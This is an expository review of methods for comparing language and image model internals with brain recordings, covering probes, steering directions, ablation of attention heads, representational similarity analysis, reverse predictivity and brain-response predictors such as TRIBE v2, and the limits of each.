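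The same approach works for pictures. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) expressed the activations of an image network, DINOv3, as combinations of 1,000 "prototypes", each of which responds to a recurring kind of visual content. They used the prototypes to predict functional MRI responses in visual areas that prefer faces, bodies, places or written words. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.394 on average across eight areas, compared with 0.338 for the network's original activations. Pictures of faces activated the prototypes with the largest weights in face areas. Principal components of the activations showed no such correspondence.

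Many of the leading prototypes for an area that prefers written words responded to pictures of food. Chen and colleagues suggest that food often has dense textures and repeated circular shapes, which may resemble strings of letters. If so, a probe that detected plates of food might match the area as well as one that detected writing.

They also raised the activations of the face prototypes, generated new pictures from the raised activations and predicted how the face areas would respond. The relative change in the predicted response averaged 0.81, compared with 0.24 when they raised random prototypes. But an encoding model produced these predictions, and the same kind of model had identified the face prototypes. The experiment included no new brain recordings, so it can't show that the altered pictures would have this effect on a person.

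### Steering a model along a brain-derived direction

*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) starts with brain recordings rather than labelling a direction in the model and then looking for it in the brain. Andric used MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories and measured how consistently the signals at pairs of sensors stayed in phase. A regression then predicted these patterns from three properties of the words: their frequency, their part of speech and how much a GPT model's embeddings changed from word to word. Averaging the predictions for each word gave it a position in a "brain atlas", which Andric separated into 20 axes.

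A linear map then predicted each word's position on the axes from the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model. Like a probe's weights, the map's weights for one axis define a direction in activation space. Adding that direction to the activations while the model generates text can steer the output.

The most robust direction tracked word frequency. It shifted the frequency of the words as intended, by 0.92 standard deviations, and slightly lowered the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text. A probe trained only on text to predict word frequency shifted the frequency the wrong way, by 0.30, and raised the perplexity. Andric argues that the brain-derived direction therefore does more than recover a statistic of the text.

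A second text-based baseline weakens that argument. Andric subtracted the model's average activation for the 50 least frequent words from its average for the 50 most frequent. Steering with this difference shifted word frequency by 1.67, nearly twice as far as the brain-derived direction did, with no significant change in perplexity. The first probe may just have been a poor direction for steering.

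Andric also checked for circularity by rebuilding the atlas without some of its inputs. Without the GPT embeddings, four main axes stayed much the same (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with the originals), so their structure does not depend on a language model. The correlation for the frequency axis dropped to 0.19 when word frequency was removed. Andric calls this axis "supervised rather than emergent" because it largely recovered word frequency, which the regression had used to predict the brain patterns.

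The rebuilt atlas also casts doubt on an axis relevant to the animal probe. This axis separated words for animate and inanimate things by 0.53 standard deviations, even after corrections for frequency, surprisal and length. But nearly the same axis appeared in the rebuilt atlas, which used only frequency and part of speech and had no information about what words mean. The axis may reflect grammar, for instance if many of the animate words are names. Steering with it raised the share of animate words by only 0.17 standard deviations.

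### Measurement choices inside the model

Evidence from inside a model also depends on how researchers collect it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) repeated four kinds of experiment used to support claims that language models resemble brains. They used 17 models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters but no brain recordings, so they tested only the model side of each comparison.

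Their main experiment steered models towards concepts. For example, they added a direction for Paris and measured how much more likely words about Paris became. When they used the same raw strength in every model, larger models in one family seemed easier to steer. But the direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation it was added to, so the relative strength differed between models. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of three choices: the units of strength, the measure of the effect, or the layer and strength at which they intervened. Steering still worked at every model size.

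Wu and colleagues found neurons that track numbers in every model, but the kind they found also depended on how they selected them. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only ones whose activity rises or falls steadily. Using a criterion that also allowed for curves, they found neurons that peak at intermediate numbers, as number neurons in biological brains do. A researcher could therefore report or deny a parallel with the brain from the same network, depending on the criterion.

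When one of the neurons that responded most selectively to a concept was fixed at a high value, the output was damaged and the concept did not appear. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did produce the concept. Some of the apparent selectivity came from choosing and testing the neurons on the same data. In one model, selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2 standard deviations on new examples.

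### Removing a part to test whether the network uses it

Ablation, the removal of part of a network, tests use more directly. For a probe with weights *w*, that part can be the direction the probe reads. Replacing every activation *h* with

*h* − (*w*ᵀ*h* / *w*ᵀ*w*) *w*

gives all stimuli the same probe score. If the network then makes more mistakes about animals, and removing random directions has no such effect, the network was using something along that direction.

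A useful part of the network can seem unimportant when it is removed, because other parts may carry the same information. Removal can also push later layers into states they never reach in normal operation, which harms performance regardless of what the removed part does. Comparing the drop in performance with the drop from random removals helps with the second problem, but not with the first.

### Three scores for each attention head

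Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used ablation to test whether a language model relies on its most brain-like parts. They studied attention heads in 17 models. An attention head is a transformer component that, at each position in the text, gives every earlier position a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of the information there. One of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, has 5,120 heads.

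The task was to continue one of eight abstract patterns. For example, "pen pen pen cup pen pen pen" follows the pattern AAABAAA, so the next word is "cup". People saw icons instead of words and picked the missing icon from four options, while the models received three solved examples before each new sequence.

The brain score uses EEG recordings that the group had made earlier. An eye tracker recorded when a participant's gaze settled on an item, and the researchers extracted the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each fixation. For each pattern, they averaged these segments at each time point and across 17 electrodes at the front of the head, which gave one waveform per pattern. The correlation distances between these waveforms form an 8 × 8 dissimilarity matrix with 28 distinct values. For each attention head, Pinier and colleagues built a matching matrix from the head's average output for each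 pattern at the end of the prompt. The brain score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices.

The causal score comes from activation patching. The researchers corrupt a prompt by replacing the first part of every sequence with random symbols, which removes the pattern. They then set one head's output to its average over intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They call the heads with the largest rises function-vector heads. A function vector is an output of these heads that helps a model perform the task demonstrated by the examples in its prompt.

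Patching thousands of heads one by one takes a long time, so for most models the researchers used a shortcut called attribution patching. Let *h* be a head's output on the spoiled prompt, *m* its average output on intact prompts and *p* the probability of the right answer. The estimated effect is

∇*p* · (*m* − *h*),

where ∇*p* is the gradient of *p* with respect to the head's output. This multiplies the change in the output by how sensitive the answer is to it. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates correlated with the results of full patching at 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. They agreed less about the order of all the heads (a rank correlation of 0.60).

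The concept score measures whether a head represents the pattern regardless of how the prompt presents it. The researchers used 1,200 prompts, 25 for each combination of eight patterns, three alphabets (English words, German words and symbols) and two formats (with and without answer options). They measured the similarity of a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same pattern and 0 for the rest. A head scores well if it gives similar outputs for AAABAAA written in German words and in symbols. Pinier and colleagues call these heads' representations concept vectors.

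Within each model, brain scores were almost unrelated to causal scores. The rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model, so brain scores do not reliably indicate abstract coding either.

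The weak relation between brain scores and causal scores is less surprising given how they are computed. Patching restores a head's average output over all eight patterns, which contains no information about the pattern in a particular prompt. The brain score depends on how the head's output differs between patterns, so a head that made the same essential contribution to every pattern could have a high causal score and a brain score near zero. A head can also have a high concept score just by separating the patterns, but its brain score depends on which patterns it places closer together.

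### Removing heads in order of each score

Ablation avoids some of these difficulties because it removes everything a head contributes. Pinier and colleagues set heads' outputs to zero at every position in the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring head and adding more heads in rank order. At each step, they measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice trials and compared it with the average accuracy after removing the same number of heads in five random orders.

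| Order of removal | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

These are averages over the 17 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing just 125 heads in causal order lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the chance level for four options. Removing heads in order of brain score did about as much damage in that model as removing them at random. Over the first 30% of heads removed, brain order was more damaging than random order in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-aligned heads do contribute to accuracy. But at its peak, the extra damage from brain order relative to random order was less than a third of that from causal order, and reaching that peak required removing almost twice as many heads.

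### Heads that attend where people look

Pinier and colleagues then examined what the most brain-aligned heads in Llama-3.1-70B attend to. Of the top 20, nine were what they call novelty heads, which attend more to a symbol that appears only once in the sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven were repetition heads, which attend more to repeated symbols. They also grouped the top 20 heads of each of the 17 models separately. A profile like that of the novelty heads appeared in all 17 models, and one like that of the repetition heads appeared in 13.

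After the researchers corrected for general preferences for certain positions, the novelty heads' attention also correlated with where people looked. The correlation averaged 0.373 and was positive in every model. Yet removing heads in order of their resemblance to the novelty profile usually did less damage than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-70B still answered 63.5% of trials correctly without the first 800 heads in that order, but less than 50% without 800 random heads.

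The resemblance to human gaze may arise because people and novelty heads both attended to the answer, not to rarity as such. In five of the eight patterns, the only symbol that appears once is also the right answer. The correlation with gaze averaged 0.47 for those patterns and 0.12 for the other three.

Another experiment suggests that removing novelty heads is not always harmless. Removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the layers where the strongest repetition heads occur lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, while removing the 130 strongest repetition heads lowered it by only 5.5. The random removals in the main experiment matched the number of heads but not their layers, so part of the difference between novelty heads and random heads may come from which layers they are in.

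The same experiment shows that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the pattern from the outputs of high-scoring concept heads in later layers. It was right on 100% of trials before the removals and after each of them, including the one that lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points.

### What the EEG matrix can represent

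All these brain scores depend on a single matrix averaged over participants, some of whom contributed more data than others. Its 28 distances are not independent, because each pattern's waveform affects seven of them. Noise in the waveform for AAABAAA, for example, would distort a quarter of the matrix. The result holds across the 17 models tested, but a better recording might still have ranked their heads differently.

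The signal may also reflect looking at the puzzles more than solving them. Participants inspected the sequences at their own pace, and the EEG around each fixation can reflect visual inspection, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. People probably scan AAABAAA differently from ABCDDCB, and that alone could make the waveforms differ. Pinier and colleagues conclude that brain alignment in their experiment mostly reflects how a model reads the stimulus. They note that using other electrodes, time windows or recording methods might identify different heads.

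### Language-selective units and brain-misaligned models

Other evidence connects brain alignment more closely with performance. A 2025 study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the language localiser from brain imaging, which contrasts sentences with non-words, for use on language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that the localiser found a subset of units whose removal significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. According to Pinier and colleagues, these units also matched the brain better than random units did.

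The other evidence comes from changing a whole model. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. They used functional MRI data from eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and from six who had read 11 stories. During training, an extra layer learned to predict the brain responses from the model's activations. The procedure reversed the learning signal from this layer back into the model, which changed the model in ways that made the responses harder to predict.

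The comparison models went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order. This controlled for the effects of further training and of the reversed signal. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the first predicted brain responses significantly worse than the second and the two did not differ significantly in how well they predicted words.

On a benchmark of more than 200 datasets, the brain-misaligned models did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). Results for GPT-2 were inconsistent when the other stories were used, where the training had removed less of the alignment. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence. They also trained models to predict brain activity better, and these outperformed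 the other retrained models in every area of language the benchmark covers.

But the benchmark measures linguistic competence with probes, which are classifiers trained to decode properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. The misaligned models had therefore lost information that probes could decode, without a detectable loss in their ability to predict words. This is good evidence that the information that predicts brain responses overlaps with the information that linguistic probes decode, but weaker evidence that the model needs that information.

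Brain responses to a story vary with how common its words are, what they mean and how they fit together. Training a model until its activations no longer predict those responses can remove information about all these properties at once. If the model then performs worse, the drop doesn't show which property mattered, or that resembling the brain had any value beyond that information.

### Why these results can all be true

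The experiments answer different questions because the researchers selected parts of the models in different ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to language, then found that those units were both important and brain-aligned. Pinier and colleagues started with brain-aligned heads and tested whether they were important.

Language-selective units can match the brain better than random units even if most brain-aligned units contribute nothing to the model's answers. Suppose a model has 10,000 units. A hundred respond selectively to language, match the brain and are essential to the model's answers. Another 2,000 match the brain just as well but contribute nothing to the answers, and the remaining 7,900 do neither. The localiser would find the hundred essential units, and they would match the brain better than random units. Selecting all the brain-aligned units would instead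 give 2,100, of which fewer than 5% would be essential.

A model could plausibly have units that match brain responses without helping it perform its task. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) note in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* that even untrained language models, which have learned nothing about language, can match brain data reasonably well. Yet in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), brain alignment tracked the development of models' knowledge of linguistic rules across 34 stages of training and eight model sizes. Such a trend over training is not enough to identify which units produce the alignment or which produce the model's answers.

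Redundancy could explain why the ablation results differ from Merlin and Toneva's. If a hundred heads all carry information about which symbols repeat, removing the 20 most brain-aligned leaves 80 that still do, and the model may answer almost as well as before. Training a model against the brain data can remove the information from all hundred. The experiments also differed. Merlin and Toneva used functional MRI from people reading stories and tested a wide range of linguistic properties, while Pinier and colleagues used EEG from people solving one kind of puzzle.

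The animal probe is closer to the AlKhamissi design, because the researcher uses a label to choose its direction and can then test separately whether that direction matches a brain area and whether the network uses it. A direction might match inferior temporal cortex even though removing it makes no difference to the network, as is apparently the case for many brain-aligned heads. The network might also depend on a direction that doesn't match the brain area, for example if the direction carries the same signal for every animal and the area's matrix mostly reflects differences among animals.

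## Where does the analogy between a model and a brain fail?

A probe can identify the category "animal" correctly and still fail to match a brain area. The brain may represent the category in a way the scanner can't detect, or the researcher may have compared the wrong layer with the wrong area. Some categories may have no corresponding brain area.

### What the scanner leaves out

A researcher can read every number in a network's activations exactly, but a functional MRI voxel gives one noisy measurement of very many neurons. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire 10 times a second for animals and 2 times a second for tools, while the other half do the reverse. The average is 6 for both animals and tools, so the voxel responds identically to them, although every neuron in it distinguishes them. Functional MRI is therefore best at finding categories whose neurons sit close together, as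 those for faces do.

fMRI also blurs responses that occur close together in time. Someone who reads ten words in three seconds produces ten overlapping blood responses, each lasting several seconds. A transformer has a separate activation for every word, so a part-of-speech probe can label all ten, but the scan can't provide a separate brain pattern to compare with each label. EEG and MEG are fast enough, but they locate the signal only roughly. With the cow-shaped mugs, EEG showed that the brain responded first to the object's appearance and later to what the object really was. An fMRI scan would blend the two responses.

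Noise in the brain data makes real matches easy to miss. Suppose the probe's matrix would correlate at 0.40 with a noise-free matrix from the brain area, but the measured brain matrix correlates at only 0.25 with the noise-free one. The expected score is then 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.10. If the standard error is 0.05, the researcher will miss the match about half the time.

As a precaution, researchers can train a classifier to tell animals from tools using the brain responses, which checks whether the recordings contain the category at all. A failure to match means little if this classifier fails too. But a classifier at chance doesn't prove that the information is absent. In one experiment, researchers used a linear map to feed functional MRI responses into a late layer of VGG-16, an image network trained on a million photographs, and then ran the remaining layers. They could decode the object's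 class this way, although ordinary classifiers trained on the brain data were at chance.

Researchers often keep only the voxels or electrodes that respond reliably. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), for example, discards electrodes whose reliability across repetitions is 0.3 or lower. This reduces noise, but the probe is then compared only with the part of the brain area that the equipment measures well, which may not be the part that represents the category.

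The brain recording can also produce a false match. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained a network to predict functional MRI responses to films and stories. Slow drifts in the scanner's signal could raise the network's scores in brain areas that were otherwise hard to predict. Removing the drifts lowered the scores considerably.

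A brain's response to an image may also depend on what the person or animal is doing, whereas an ordinary image network computes the same activations for a photograph whatever the task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 images twice, once passively and once while telling objects apart. The researchers expected a better match during the task because the networks were trained to recognise objects, but the match was worse. A probe that fails against passive recordings might therefore do better or worse against recordings from a brain that is using the probe's category.

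### Which layer belongs to which area?

Brain areas have fixed positions on the cortex and known connections. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with many attention heads, and nothing in its design assigns a layer to V1 or inferior temporal cortex. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a category that becomes readable at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 30.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* notes that modern networks often have far more layers than the visual pathway has known areas. Researchers usually compare a brain area with one layer at a time, which assumes that each area has a single matching layer. But an area could correspond to units spread over several layers.

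Cichy and colleagues' maps give some support for pairing early layers with early areas and late layers with late ones. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) likewise finds that the order of layers in vision networks, but not in language models, captures how the cortex transforms pictures of scenes. The VGG-16 experiment is evidence against this pairing even for vision, because a late layer worked best when the researchers fed responses from V1 into the network. Because pairings depend on the method, an early layer's failure to match V1 isn't strong evidence about what that layer represents.

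Many researchers report whichever layer scores best instead of choosing one in advance. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain responses, worked this way in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), except for a network whose parts were already assigned to brain areas. But the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers truly matches an area, and each score has an independent error of 0.02. The best layer will score about 0.04 on average. The average would be about 0.03 with 12 layers and 0.05 with 80, so a deeper model has an advantage just because it has more layers. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

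Searching over attention heads is riskier because there are so many. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and the EEG matrix for the eight abstract patterns has only 28 distances. If all 5,120 heads had random matrices with 28 independent distances, the best match would still have a rank correlation above 0.6 with the EEG matrix.

Ryskina and colleagues corrected for the search over layers by repeating it on shuffled data. Choosing the layer on half the photographs and scoring it on the other half also corrects for it. Checking a probe usually requires no search, because the relevant layer is the one the probe reads. A better match ten layers later is evidence about a different set of activations.

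Other analysis choices can matter as much as the choice of layer. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* re-examines an influential finding that left-to-right transformers, specifically the GPT-2 family, were uniquely brain-like. The original analysis split the text at random into training and test data and used only the activation at the last token. When the new analysis kept neighbouring text in the same split and used the best way of extracting activations for each model, these transformers no longer consistently beat bidirectional models or recurrent networks.

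### Distances that ignore the axes

Suppose a network has two units, and a dog produces the activations (1, 0) while a hammer produces (0, 1). The first unit looks like a dog detector. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the dog produces (0.71, −0.71) and the hammer (0.71, 0.71). The first unit now responds equally to both, but the Euclidean distance between the dog and the hammer is still 1.41.

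RSA with Euclidean distances can't distinguish two networks whose activations differ only by a rotation of the axes. (Correlation distance can change a little under rotation, because it subtracts the average over units.) An RSA match therefore can't support a claim that a particular unit detects dogs. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) points out that linear encoding models have the same limitation, which is a drawback in brain areas that favour particular categories.

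A linear probe gives every stimulus the same score if its weights rotate with the activations. The readout matrix therefore doesn't depend on the axes, so RSA's invariance to rotation doesn't weaken a claim about the direction a probe reads. The invariance is a problem for a claim that a single neuron is the animal detector when the evidence is an RSA match for the whole layer.

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) developed a score that depends on the individual units. If two networks have the same number of units, the units of the second can be reordered to match those of the first as closely as possible. If the numbers differ, each unit's weight is divided among the units of the other network. For example, when a three-unit network is matched to a six-unit network, each of the three units distributes a third of the total weight, and each of the six receives a sixth.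 The method finds the distribution that gives the highest weighted average correlation between matched units, and that average is the score.

Soft matching limits the share of weight each unit can receive, which prevents a large network from matching everything. For example, a network X could have three units, a network Y three entirely different ones, and a network Z copies of all six. If we match each unit in X and Y to its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. Under soft matching, each unit in X can place only half its weight on its copy in Z, so X and Z score 50%.

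Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether a network's axes are arbitrary. They took pairs of image networks, rotated one network's activations in small steps, and found that the match fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened across different starting weights, architectures and training photographs, in both early and late layers. Networks therefore tend to develop individual units that are more alike than chance would produce, though far from identical. A likely reason is that a network applies its nonlinear functions to each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, which makes the units' axes different from any others.

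They then compared four image networks with the brains of four people who had viewed 1,000 scenes three times each. Linear prediction ranked all the combinations of network and visual pathway similarly. With soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformers did. All the networks also matched this pathway better than the two other visual pathways, a difference that analyses with linear prediction had not shown. However, the brain "units" were voxels, which pool the responses of many neurons, so the result can't show that a network's units resemble single neurons.

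Later findings are mixed. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that the axes are consistent between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that the units in image networks that prefer faces, bodies or places lack the stable response profiles of the human areas with the same preferences. These units were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those areas' responses. Axes can be more alike than expected by chance while the category-selective units still differ. To validate a single "animal" unit, a researcher would have to compare that unit's responses with the brain's, and the match may be poor even if the layer as a whole matches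 well.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Most comparisons of networks with brains use encoding models, which predict brain responses from the network's activity but not the reverse. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies of language models, 22 of which used this method. An encoding model can give a network a high score even if most of the network has nothing to do with the brain. Suppose a brain area's responses vary along 10 dimensions, and a network has those 10 and another 90. A regression can use only the shared 10 to predict the area perfectly. The reverse regression, from the area to the network, would fail on the other 90.

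This also favours large models. López-Cardona and colleagues report that in one study they reviewed, the apparent benefit of size shrank or even reversed when researchers compared trained language models with untrained ones that had the same number of dimensions.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) ran the comparison in both directions in *Reverse Predictivity*, using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the main set had 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms.

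Networks that predicted the neurons well, explaining about 50% of the variance, often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar also used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, and this worked equally well in both directions. An electrode array samples very few neurons, but if that were the only reason the neurons failed to predict some units, one monkey's neurons should have trouble predicting the other's too. The comparison doesn't completely rule out this explanation, since arrays in the same part of two brains might miss the same information.

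Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons can predict "common" and the rest "unique". The common units were more closely related to behaviour, and York University quotes Kar as saying that the parts of the models that align with the brain are also better at predicting what people do. This supports using a brain to check whether a network's category resembles the human one. It doesn't show that the unique units are useless to the network, and the ablations of attention heads suggest that a part's resemblance to the brain can be a poor guide to how much a model depends on that part.

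The abstract for Muzellec's talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that greater capacity and better performance on a single task made networks better at predicting neurons, but made the networks harder to predict from neurons. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve prediction in both directions.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) changed the asymmetry without using brain data in training. They trained an image network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same photograph, and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance fell from each principal component to the next. They then compared the network with responses to 3,200 images at 168 recording sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. When the variance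 fell most steeply, the share of the network's variance that the neurons explained rose from 12% to 29%.

This also made the network worse at explaining the neurons' responses. Kostousov and colleagues call that loss modest, but their combined index, the harmonic mean of the two scores, rose only from about 20% to 31%. If the index comes from the average scores, the network's score for explaining the neurons must have fallen from roughly 60% to roughly 33%. The network's activations also occupied fewer effective dimensions, which left less for the neurons' responses to predict. A reverse score can therefore rise because a network has become simpler, even if what remains is no more brain-like than before.

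RSA gives the same score whether the network is compared with the brain or the brain with the network. If the network has dimensions that the brain responses lack, they change the distances between the network's responses to different stimuli and can lower the score. But dimensions with little variance barely affect those distances, so they barely lower the score, and the probe may be reading one of them.

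The researcher can apply the reverse test to the probe itself by fitting a regression that predicts the probe's score for each photograph from the recorded neurons, then testing it on new photographs. How well one monkey's neurons predict another's would provide a standard. As with RSA, the test should also measure predictions within categories and include furry objects and hairless animals. If the neurons can't predict the score, the probe may be reading a direction unique to the model, though that direction could still carry the category in a form the brain doesn't share.

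Two proposals set stricter standards. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends finding the strictest kind of mapping that still translates accurately between the brains of different animals, then using only that kind, in both directions, between a network and a brain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a network's activations should be indistinguishable from brain responses within the normal variation between individuals. These are reasonable tests of whether a network is a good model of a brain, but a probe could read "animal" correctly in a network that fails both.

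### Categories with no brain area

"Animal" is an unusually favourable category for this check. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) measures how well brains and image networks preserve the same changes along different axes, such as from inanimate to animate. It compares each axis with shuffled data, and a lower score means better preservation. Animacy scored 0.39, the best of the six main axes in all five participants. The axes for whether an object can be held or ridden, and whether it is made of metal or natural material, all scored about 0.73 or 0.74. A probe for "made of metal" might therefore match the brain poorly even if it were as accurate as the animal probe and free of confounds.

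Many properties that researchers look for in language models are further from anything with a known brain area. One example is a probe for "this is a test", meant to detect whether a model represents its current input as part of an evaluation. Another is a probe for a programming concept, such as a variable that code uses before giving it a value. People can think about both, but a researcher still wouldn't know which brain area to compare or what pattern to expect there. A researcher who scanned people reading code and searched the whole brain would again face the problem of choosing the best of hundreds of scores.

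A network can also have a real category that brains lack. For example, Gemma 2 2B has a feature for the number of tokens in a sentence. Language models receive text as tokens, but human readers never see them.

In these cases, a failure to match is almost no evidence against the probe. Suppose the chance of a match is 15% if the probe reads the intended category and 10% if it reads a surface feature (both numbers are invented). A failure then lowers the probability that the probe reads the category from 50% to 49%. With the ordinary photographs of animals and tools, a failure lowers it to 20%.

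### Brain responses predicted by AI models

If no existing scans used the right stimuli, a researcher could try predicting the brain responses. d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta built TRIBE v2 for this purpose. They trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories, and tested it on 695 others. Its weights are public, so anyone can give it a video, a recording or a text and get a predicted response for each of 20,484 points on the cortex.

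TRIBE v2's predictions are good by the standards of the field. On the cleanest test data, their correlation with the group's average response was nearly 0.4, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave the model pictures from standard localisers, it predicted the strongest responses in the expected areas for faces, places, bodies and written words.

Instead of processing the stimulus directly, TRIBE v2 uses the activations of three existing AI models: Llama-3.2-3B for text, Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0 for sound and V-JEPA 2 for video. These models' weights stay fixed. A transformer combines their activations over 100 seconds, and a final layer turns the result into predicted brain responses. If *f*(*s*) stands for the three models' activations for a stimulus *s*, the predicted response is *g*(*f*(*s*)), and training on brain scans changes only *g*. If two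 stimuli have the same *f*(*s*), TRIBE v2 predicts the same response to both, even if a real brain would respond to them differently.

Comparing a probe with brain responses predicted by TRIBE v2 is circular, because TRIBE v2 bases its predictions on the activations of other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and V-JEPA 2. If the probe reads Llama-3.2-3B, its matrix may match the predicted brain matrix because both come partly from the same activations. Using a probe on another language model helps less than it seems to, since that model has probably learned from similar text and may rely on the same surface features. Similarly, if V-JEPA 2 confuses fur with animals, TRIBE v2 can carry that confusion into its predicted response in inferior temporal cortex, and a fur probe in another image network will match it.

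The function *g* contains real information about brains, because it was fitted to real scans, and it has learned which features matter in which brain areas. But it learned this from films, stories and short clips in which fur and animals usually occur together, and its training did not require it to separate them. The problem is worse for a probe of a programming concept. TRIBE v2 will produce a response map for a page of code just as it does for a film, but it was not trained on scans of people reading code. And because d'Ascoli and colleagues modelled people as passive observers, the map would leave out whatever happens in a programmer's brain during the search for a bug.

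The predicted responses are also weak in early visual areas, which an image probe needs as a control. To save memory, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the video model's activations over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. They expect this to make predictions worse in early visual areas, so a probe that fails to match the predicted V1 responses might well match real ones.

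Before a real scan, a researcher could still use TRIBE v2 to choose photographs for which the animal and fur accounts make different predictions, but the evidence about the probe would come from the new recordings.

### What follows from a match?

Even with perfect recordings from the right area, a match doesn't prove that the probe reads the category. If the probe reads the category, its readouts will match the area, but they could also match for another reason, as in the mimic effect. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained last night, because a cleaning lorry might have gone past. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin made this objection in 2023 to the claim that a network works as a brain does if it predicts the brain's responses. In the same year, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that the usual collections of images don't test which features produce the good predictions, and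 called for experiments that manipulate those features.

One reply is that scientific evidence rarely works by deduction. A wet street makes it more likely that it rained, and a match with brain responses can likewise make it more likely that the probe reads the category. The inference therefore has some value, but Bowers and colleagues' practical point still holds, because a match raises the odds substantially only when the stimuli are controlled.

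Muzellec, by contrast, argues in the talk abstract that networks remain the strongest mechanistic hypotheses about how the brain works, and that reverse predictivity can help researchers build better ones. On this view, a mismatch is a reason to improve the network, as it would be for any scientific model. This defends networks as theories of the brain, but it gives little help to someone checking a probe, who has to work with the network as it is.

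The resemblance between models and brains may be more than an accident of one network or one set of images. A comparison of networks with varied architectures and training tasks found that they represent natural images along a shared set of dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human functional MRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If unrelated networks and brains all arrive at the same few dimensions, this suggests that the dimensions reflect something about the visual world that any good system has to represent.

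That would make a brain match more meaningful for a probe that reads one of the shared dimensions. But the same result implies that nearly everything else in the network could change without much effect on its RSA score. A layer's match with the brain gives almost no support to a probe that reads any other dimension, and a failure to match is little evidence against it.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measures how consistently a group of brains or artificial networks represents each image. How much the brains agreed on an image was largely unrelated to how much the networks agreed on it. This was true even in the high-level visual areas, whose role is closest to what the networks were trained to do.

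A model can also match brains that lack the concepts in question. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used language models, which received only captions, to predict responses to 1,000 photographs in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques. The pattern of results was markedly similar in the two species. Macaques have no language, so the language models' success in predicting human visual cortex doesn't show that language organises it. Captions and visual responses can agree because both depend on what is in the photograph. But a photograph of a furry animal would make the fur as available to every network and brain as the animal itself, so a dimension they all share could still represent fur rather than animals. The photographs of slippers and eels could test this.
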